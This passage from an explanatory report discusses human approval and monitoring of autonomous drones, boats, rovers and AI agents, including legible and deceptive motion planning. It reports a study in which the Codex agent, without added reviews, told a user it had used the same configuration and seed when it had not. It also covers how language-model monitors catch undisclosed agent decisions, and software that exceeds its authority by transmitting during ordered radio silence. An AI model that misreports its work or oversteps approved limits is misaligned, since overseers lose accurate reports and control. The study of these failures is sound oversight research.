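| The officer approves | Example | New request when | If nobody answers | How the officer learns of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | "Boat 3 leaves at 0410 by this route" | Any action must change | Use a fallback approved in advance, such as returning to the quay | From the request |
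| Permitted variations | "Drone 2 or drone 4 may take over sector 3" | No permitted variation works | Use the fallback, or keep doing the parts that still work | From a record of the variation used |
| A goal with limits | "Search by 0540 and never fly over the village" | No plan fits the limits, or the goal may no longer make sense | Do what the limits still allow | From a comparison of the approved and actual routes |

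Exact approval suits irreversible actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) simulates a lunar base where a robot needs permission from the ground before it removes a module from a powered unit. In one test, the researchers inserted such a removal at the front of the robot's plan and set the ground to refuse it. The removal needed permission because of the type of action it was, however small a part of the plan.

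Waiting for an answer can be unsafe, because a hovering drone uses its battery and may come down in the sea. The officer therefore has to approve the fallback along with the plan. Under radio silence, the vehicles will have to use the fallback whenever they would otherwise ask for an answer.

Approving a goal with limits gives the machine the most room to adapt. NASA uses this approach when Perseverance, its rover on Mars, drives itself. The rover's navigation software can't recognise some sand traps, so human planners mark them as keep-out zones. Otherwise, one planner told SpaceNews, the rover would "bomb right through" a flat patch of sand.

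This arrangement depends on the software having the right limits. Suppose the software wrongly put the keep-out zone inland instead of over Karsa village, but the six routes the officer approved happened to miss the village anyway. If drone 3 then fails, the software draws new routes, checks them against the inland zone and sends a drone over the village. An officer who lets the software replan therefore has to check the limits as well as the routes, because the routes can look right even when a limit is wrong.

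Limits also don't cover what to do when an unforeseen event affects the purpose of the order. In Shattuck and Woods's study, company commanders often diverged from their superiors in that situation, even after briefing back their plans.

If the fleet is in radio contact, the software can tell the officer about each change. But most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them, so putting a new route on the map may not be enough. Their experiment didn't test whether operators noticed that a plan had changed. A message could give the cause, the difference and any effect on the limits:

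> Drone 3 has failed. Drone 2 now searches the south beach after the middle beach. The search ends at 0520 instead of 0430. All zones are unchanged.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

Earlier Mars rovers usually started each activity at a fixed time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that ground teams allowed so much time for each activity that an overrun would cancel the next one in fewer than one plan in 100. A study found that the Curiosity rover's activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then used energy to stay awake until the next start time.

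Perseverance can adjust its own schedule. Its onboard planner entered primary operations on 5 October 2023, as Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, report. People on Earth still choose the activities and their priorities, and they can approve several kinds of variation:

- The rover carries out an optional activity only if enough time and energy remain.
- A "switch group" offers a few versions of an activity that need different amounts of time or energy.
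- An expanding activity continues up to a limit, such as driving until a set time.

The planner makes a new schedule every hour while the rover is awake. It also makes one when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, and when an activity ends early or late by more than a set margin. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had run 10,688 scheduling cycles over 384 plans by 25 September 2025, or about 28 per plan. The rover has few chances to contact Earth and may get instructions for several days at once, so nobody could approve each new schedule.

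Ground teams need to know the range of things a plan might lead the rover to do. Gaines and colleagues describe a tool that simulates a plan many times with different outcomes and activity durations, and an interface for exploring the results. Both were prototypes in April 2022, when the mission was still deciding which tools to use. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) says that the ground and onboard schedulers share a core algorithm, which should make the predictions more accurate. A related design in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) overlays the results of all the runs on one timeline and uses shading to show the possible values.

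The planner also uses a fairly simple method. It takes the activities in order of priority, and once it has placed one in a schedule, it doesn't move or delete it to make room for another. This saves computing time and probably makes the rover's choices easier to predict.

Engineers couldn't test every possible outcome before they put the planner in charge. Chien reports that they mostly tested one capability at a time, and converted plans that had already run on Mars into the new format. They tried the planner on the rover three times between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff completed training before it took over. Ground teams can also protect weak points in a plan. For example, if a drive must start by a certain time, they can set a cutoff for the activities before it.

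By an informal count, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities over more than 300 Martian days. These added about 7.7% to the activities the team had scheduled directly. No anomaly has forced the mission back to fixed schedules. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) gives newer totals of over 400 plans and over 700 Martian days by December 2025.

Chien works at the laboratory that built the planner. These figures measure reliability and productivity, not how often the ground team correctly predicted what the rover would do. The coast officer's job is also harder in some respects. The rover's team specifies each activity in detail, so the planner has little language to interpret, and the rover has no opponents who, like the raiders, can change their plans in response to it.

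### Reviewing an agent's changes

A language model agent that works for hours can depart from its plan in ways nobody listed beforehand. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a review process for such agents and tried it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before Codex carries out a plan, an ambiguity review looks for important choices the user left open. Before Codex reports back, an adjustment review compares its actions with the plan and assesses whether any change needs further checks, disclosure or approval. A third review checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

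In one case, Codex had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. The usual way of running the program failed, so Codex switched to a backup that ran the problems one after another. The backup also generated each problem's random numbers differently, which made the comparison less fair. Without the reviews, Codex told the user about the backup but not about the random numbers, and said it had used the same configuration and seed. With the reviews, it found the difference, corrected it and ran the comparison again.

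A message about a change can therefore be true and still leave out something the officer needs to know. For example, "Drone 2 now searches the south beach" leaves out that drone 2 has a noisier engine and may alert the raiders.

The ambiguity review caught a different problem. A user wanted the best settings for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, but hadn't said whether overall accuracy mattered more than finding every relevant item. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and told the user only afterwards. With the review, Codex asked first. The user also chose accuracy, so asking gave the user control over the decision but didn't change the priority.

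Sun and colleagues ran five such cases, once with the reviews and once without. Codex handled all five better with the reviews, but the researchers had adapted the cases from known failures, and with only one run of each, the improvement could be due to chance. Codex also did the reviewing, so it could miss an error that came from its own false assumption.

In a larger study, Sun and colleagues used eight language models as monitors to find decisions that a user should check. They gave each monitor either the original material or a version that grouped related evidence and linked it to its source. In one part of the study, they changed five behaviours in each of 100 programs without causing the existing tests to fail. Grouping the evidence helped all eight models locate the changes. The best model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.71 out of 1.

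Another part used records of real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The monitors saw only what came before the objection. Even with grouped evidence, the best models cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions. Three models also had to separate 50 sessions that contained a decision worth disclosing from 50 that didn't:

| Monitor, with grouped evidence | Raised an alert when it should | Raised an alert when it shouldn't |
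|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert about nearly everything. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but if only one session in ten contained a decision worth disclosing, about 73% of its alerts would still be false. Such alerts would add to the requests that officers learn to approve without reading.

Sun and colleagues also examined why three of the monitors failed. In every failure in the real sessions, the monitor had the evidence but didn't identify it as important. This also explained between 69% and 81% of failures in the other two parts of the test. Human reviewers make the same mistake when they approve a plan that contains a visible error.

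The adjustment review also comes late for physical vehicles, because a drone can't undo a flight over the village the way Codex can rerun a comparison. The coast software would have to review a change before any vehicle acted on it. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether people make better decisions after reading such disclosures.

### Replanning and exceeding authority

Replanning is legitimate when it changes how a machine pursues an approved goal and stays within the approved limits. A machine exceeds its authority when it does something the approval doesn't cover, even if this serves the goal. If drone 2 takes over the south beach under a rule that allows it, the software has replanned. If the software switches on a transmitter even once to request a newer weather forecast, it has exceeded its authority. The number of changed actions doesn't determine whether a change is authorized,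 so reassigning all ten vehicles may be within the approval.

A drone that flies over Karsa because its keep-out zone is inland has a different fault. It has misread the order, and a better restatement or map could expose the mistake before launch. Neither would do much about software that restates "keep radio silence" correctly and then transmits. To prevent that, the officer needs a barrier that the planner can't override, such as a switch on the quay that cuts power to the transmitters.

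## Motion that shows what the machine intends

After launch, an observer can sometimes tell from where a vehicle goes that it has misread its order. If the software ranks boats by current speed, a drone will head for the ferry and ignore the speedboat waiting off the beach. The sooner someone can tell which boat the drone is heading for, the more time they have to stop the drone. Roboticists have therefore studied how a machine can move so that people recognise its goal early. Unlike a plan preview, movement needs no screen or radio link, but it helps only once the vehicle is under way and only if the observer can see it.

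### Predictable and legible paths

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal, and legible if it lets observers who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

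Both definitions assume that people expect a machine to move efficiently. A cost C measures inefficiency, for example by the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

> predictability of a path = exp(−C[path])

For legibility, the software estimates what an observer would conclude from the part of the path seen so far. Suppose a drone has flown from its start S to its current position Q:

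> P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path from S to Q] − V(Q→G)) ÷ exp(−V(S→G))

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the drone moved, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to the goal. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the cost of the best path from the start, so G becomes less probable if the drone has gone out of its way to reach it. The sign ∝ means the software then scales the results so that all the goals' probabilities add up to 100%.

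The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, during the movement:

> legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It starts high and falls to zero, because recognising the goal is most useful early on.

### A drone and two coves

Suppose two coves lie 8 km north of the quay, one 3 km west and the other 3 km east. A drone is going to the eastern cove, but the observer at first thinks both coves are equally likely. Each path's score is its length in kilometres, and lower is better.

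The direct path to the cove is 8.5 km long. A curved path of 9.1 km swings east early, taking the drone to a point 2 km east and 2 km north of the quay, then to one 3 km east and 4 km north. From there the drone flies due north to the cove.

Two kilometres north on the direct path, the drone is 6.41 km from the eastern cove and 7.08 km from the western one. The difference of 0.67 km makes the eastern cove about twice as likely (e^0.67 = 1.95), or 66%. The same calculation at other points gives:

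| Distance north of the quay | Probability of the eastern cove, direct path | Probability of the eastern cove, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 50% | 50% |
| 2 km | 66% | 85% |
| 4 km | 85% | 96% |
| 6 km | 97% | 99% |

If the four rows have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the direct path has a legibility score of 0.67 and the curved path 0.75. But the curved path's predictability score is about 40% lower, because the path is half a kilometre longer. An observer who knew the drone was going east would expect it to fly there directly.

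The curve doesn't help with every goal. If there were a third cove midway between the other two, a drone heading for it couldn't curve either way without suggesting one of its neighbours, so its most legible path would be the direct one. When goals are close together, the drone needs a wider curve to show which one it is heading for.

When Dragan and Srinivasa penalised paths for coming near an obstacle, the legible path still passed closer to it than an observer would expect, because this made the goal clearer. A designer of the coast software would therefore have to treat the zone around Karsa as a fixed limit, or a drone might cut towards the village to show where it was going.

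The formula can also favour absurd exaggeration. With two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further away from the wrong one, even when a real observer would start to think the machine was broken or doing something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore sets a maximum cost for the path, which it calls a trust region. In the paper's tests, motion within the trust region became significantly more legible to novices, but paths beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the robot's goal.

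### What observers expected

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the difference between the two properties. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together. One group imagined the movement they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Another group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

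The direct path scored 0.8 points higher than the curved path on a seven-point scale of how well the motion matched expectations. The curved path scored higher on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, 6.75 compared with 5.73. Guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

Contrary to the theory, people found HERB's curved path at least as predictable as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. A path is predictable only to someone who judges efficiency by the same measure the software uses, and an officer who has never flown a drone may not know that a detour saves battery in a headwind.

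Newer planners learn legible movement from data. According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), Wallkötter and colleagues trained one on examples labelled with existing legibility measures, and Bronars and colleagues used such measures to guide a generative model. If those measures are wrong about people, these planners can be wrong in the same way. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses diffusion models, a type of generative model, to adjust how strongly a movement expresses its goal.

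### Making tea beside a robot

Working next to a moving robot arm is harder than watching a video of one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with the robot HERB. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, the last of which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

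In the test order, the possible cups stood close together. Participants recognised the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, participants did equally well with both kinds of motion.

The time to finish the whole order did not fall significantly. Some people recognised the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which delayed the tea. On the coast this would be a useful habit, because an observer who looks again may correct a hasty guess about where a boat is heading.

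Participants also saw intentions the robot did not have. Some thought it was searching when it took the functional path, and one said it "tricked me". The path was erratic because its planner worked partly at random and the researchers had chosen its least legible results. A soldier who sees a drone wander because of a software fault might likewise conclude that it is looking for something.

Participants also rated the legible path as more predictable, though it was less direct. In a follow-up, 16 people watched the videos without having to infer a goal, and chose the direct path as the expected one about 70% of the time. People who find a movement easy to work with may therefore decide afterwards that they had expected it. A unit that wants to know whether its operators can predict a vehicle's movement should ask them where it will go before it moves.

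### Drones that arc, ease and back up

A drone has no arm or face, so Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, borrowed three techniques from animated films. The drone could fly in an arc, speed up and slow down smoothly ("easing"), or first back away from its target to warn that it was about to move ("anticipation"). In an online study, 85 people watched videos of a simulated drone in a warehouse, paused each one when they thought they knew what the drone would do next, and chose one of four answers.

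| Technique | Effect across all scenes on a score for early, correct answers |
|---|---|
| Easing | Higher |
| Anticipation | Lower |
| Arcs | No reliable effect |

Anticipation probably did badly because the drone first flew backwards for almost a third of the distance to its target, so people had to wait longer to see where it was going. No technique significantly improved accuracy for any single manoeuvre, but arcs combined with easing improved the score when the drone was avoiding a person.

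The result for arcs differs from that of the two-cove example because these arcs had a preset shape, whereas Dragan's planner calculates a curve that leads away from the other possible goals. An arc that doesn't separate the goals gives the observer little extra information.

Szafir and colleagues then flew a real drone around 24 people, using the techniques that had scored best for each manoeuvre. Participants preferred this flight to a plain one, found it more natural and felt safer. The researchers did not measure whether people predicted the drone's movements better, so the ratings can't show that the flight revealed the drone's intentions.

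A drone can also signal its direction without changing its path. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) added signals to two commercial drones in *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*. With three of the signal designs, people predicted where the drone would go significantly faster and more accurately than without a signal.

### Drawing the path in the air

Sometimes a vehicle can't move more legibly, as when a drone flying between two buildings has only one safe path. *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) gives clutter and changing surroundings as reasons to try augmented reality instead. A headset overlays images on what the wearer sees, so the software can show the drone's route in the air without changing how it flies.

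Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, tested this idea. Wei (2019), in seminar slides with the same title, describes the experiment. Sixty people had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as they could at workstations they shared with a drone. If the drone came to their station, they had to move at least two metres away and wait for it to leave. Everyone wore a headset, and there were four designs and a version with no images:

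| Design | What the wearer saw | Improved efficiency, according to Wei |
|---|---|---|
| NavPoints | Lines to the drone's destinations, with arrival times, waiting times and speeds | Yes |
| Arrow | An arrow along the exact path | Yes |
| Gaze | A flying eye in place of the drone, which showed where its front was | Yes |
| Utilities | A radar-like display of where the drone was | Not among the designs that improved it |

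NavPoints also made the drone's intentions clearest. This matters for military displays because Utilities, like an ordinary map symbol, showed the drone's position but not where it would go next. With only 12 people per design, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from Utilities. But an officer whose map shows only current positions shouldn't expect the gains that came from showing destinations.

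Like a plan preview, the lines and arrow show the software's plan, including any misreading of the order. If a fault or a gust pushes the drone off its route, the drawing may not match the drone's movement, and the movement is then the better evidence.

### Watching from a command post

The participants in these experiments watched one machine, most of them at close range. The officer would instead see ten symbols on a map, and only if the vehicles were allowed to report their positions.

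A movement that is clear from one angle may be invisible from another. *SLOT-V* (2022) reports that researchers have dealt with this by projecting the path and the possible goals onto a plane facing the observer, then calculating legibility there. For the officer, this plane is the map. Szafir's drone arced over a person in the laboratory to avoid them, but on a map seen from above, that arc would look like a straight line. The swing towards the eastern cove would show up only if the map refreshed often enough and the officer could see a shift of about a kilometre at that scale.

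The officer also has to watch each drone early in its flight, because the legibility score gives most weight to that part. If all ten drones leave together and the officer watches each in turn for 20 seconds, the first goes unwatched for three minutes before its second look. At 60 km/h, it covers 3 km in that time and may have finished the part of its curve that shows where it is going. Software could stagger the launches, but that would delay the search.

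The goal of a group of vehicles may differ from the goal of any one of them. For example, three drones that spread out might be searching a bay or surrounding a boat. If each drone exaggerates its path to make its own destination clear, the formation may become harder to recognise. Showing the group's destination on a display would avoid this conflict.

Approval creates another difficulty, because the officer already has an idea of where each vehicle is going. Suppose the officer approved a flight to the western cove and is 95% sure the software understood, but the drone is actually flying to the eastern one. The formula then starts with a probability of 5% for the eastern cove:

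| Distance north of the quay | Officer's probability that the drone is going east, direct path | Officer's probability that the drone is going east, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 9% | 23% |
| 4 km | 23% | 57% |
| 6 km | 63% | 80% |

After 2 km on the curved path, an observer with no expectations would be 85% sure that the drone was going east, but the officer would still think it was probably going west. These figures come from the model, and real people may change their minds faster or slower. The legibility tests described here may overstate how quickly an officer would notice a misreading, because nobody in them had approved a different goal beforehand.

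Movement also reveals only some misreadings. An observer can see that a drone is flying towards the ferry, but not which rule it used to choose that target. If the software has read 0600 as 1600, the drones may set off in the right direction but search too slowly. A drone that ignores a keep-out zone looks the same as one that is allowed to cross it. The two boats with working transponders could follow the correct routes while still broadcasting their positions.

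### What an opponent learns

Like the officer, the raiders can be 85% sure after 2 km that the drone is going to the eastern cove if they see the curved path, and they can then land at the western one.

Software can reverse the formula to hide a goal. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. In the example, the drone could fly 4 km straight north before turning towards the eastern cove. For the first half of the journey, an observer would give each cove a probability of 50%. This path is 9.0 km long, about the same as the legible one, so hiding the goal would use about as much battery as showing it.

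The officer can avoid the conflict by not relying on movement. If the vehicles are allowed to transmit, a drone can fly an ambiguous path and send the officer an encrypted message such as "drone 2 is going to the eastern cove." This is also more precise than a curve in the flight path. But the message must be generated from the destination the drone is actually using, and transmitting it may give away the drone's position.

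Under radio silence, the officer in a command post receives no message and cannot see the vehicle move. A legible path would then inform only people near the vehicle, who for most of the night are more likely to be raiders than friendly forces. Once the coast fleet is out of sight of friendly forces, it should therefore fly the path that best serves the search.

A path designed to conceal the goal can also mislead friendly observers. A sailor who sees a drone heading for what looks like the wrong cove may try to stop a mission that is going well. Anyone with the authority to abort the mission would need to know about the feint in advance.

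### On the quay and beside a ground robot

Movement is more useful when friendly troops can see the vehicle and the enemy can't. Soldiers walking beside a ground robot that carries their supplies need to know whether it will pass to their left or right. They may be unable to look at a tablet, and a radio message would take longer to understand than a clear early turn. Dragan's tea experiment is the closest match, though the soldiers would also face noise, darkness and rough ground. The robot would have to turn without blocking anyone's path.

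The quay is another such place. If the boats turned towards their assigned sectors within the first 200 metres, instead of leaving in a line and separating later, a sailor with a list of the sectors could see that boat 3 had turned the wrong way. If the list were written in advance, the sailor would be less tempted to decide that the turn looked right. If the quay is hidden from the open coast, the turn would reveal little to the raiders.

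This works as a cue to abort only if the sailor can still stop the boat. Under radio silence, the sailor might use a lamp signal, with the boat set to return when its camera recognises it. The boat must also be close enough to see the lamp. At 20 knots, it covers 200 metres in about 20 seconds, so the sailor would have little time to call the officer and would need permission to act alone.

The effects of legible motion on the nature and quality of the corrections people give a robot are still unclear, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes them as largely unexplored. Earlier work had found that legible motion could make this feedback more informative and could also increase people's trust and comfort. On the quay, however, greater trust could make the sailor slower to raise the lamp. A unit could test this by sending some boats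 the wrong way during an exercise and counting how many the sailors stop in time.
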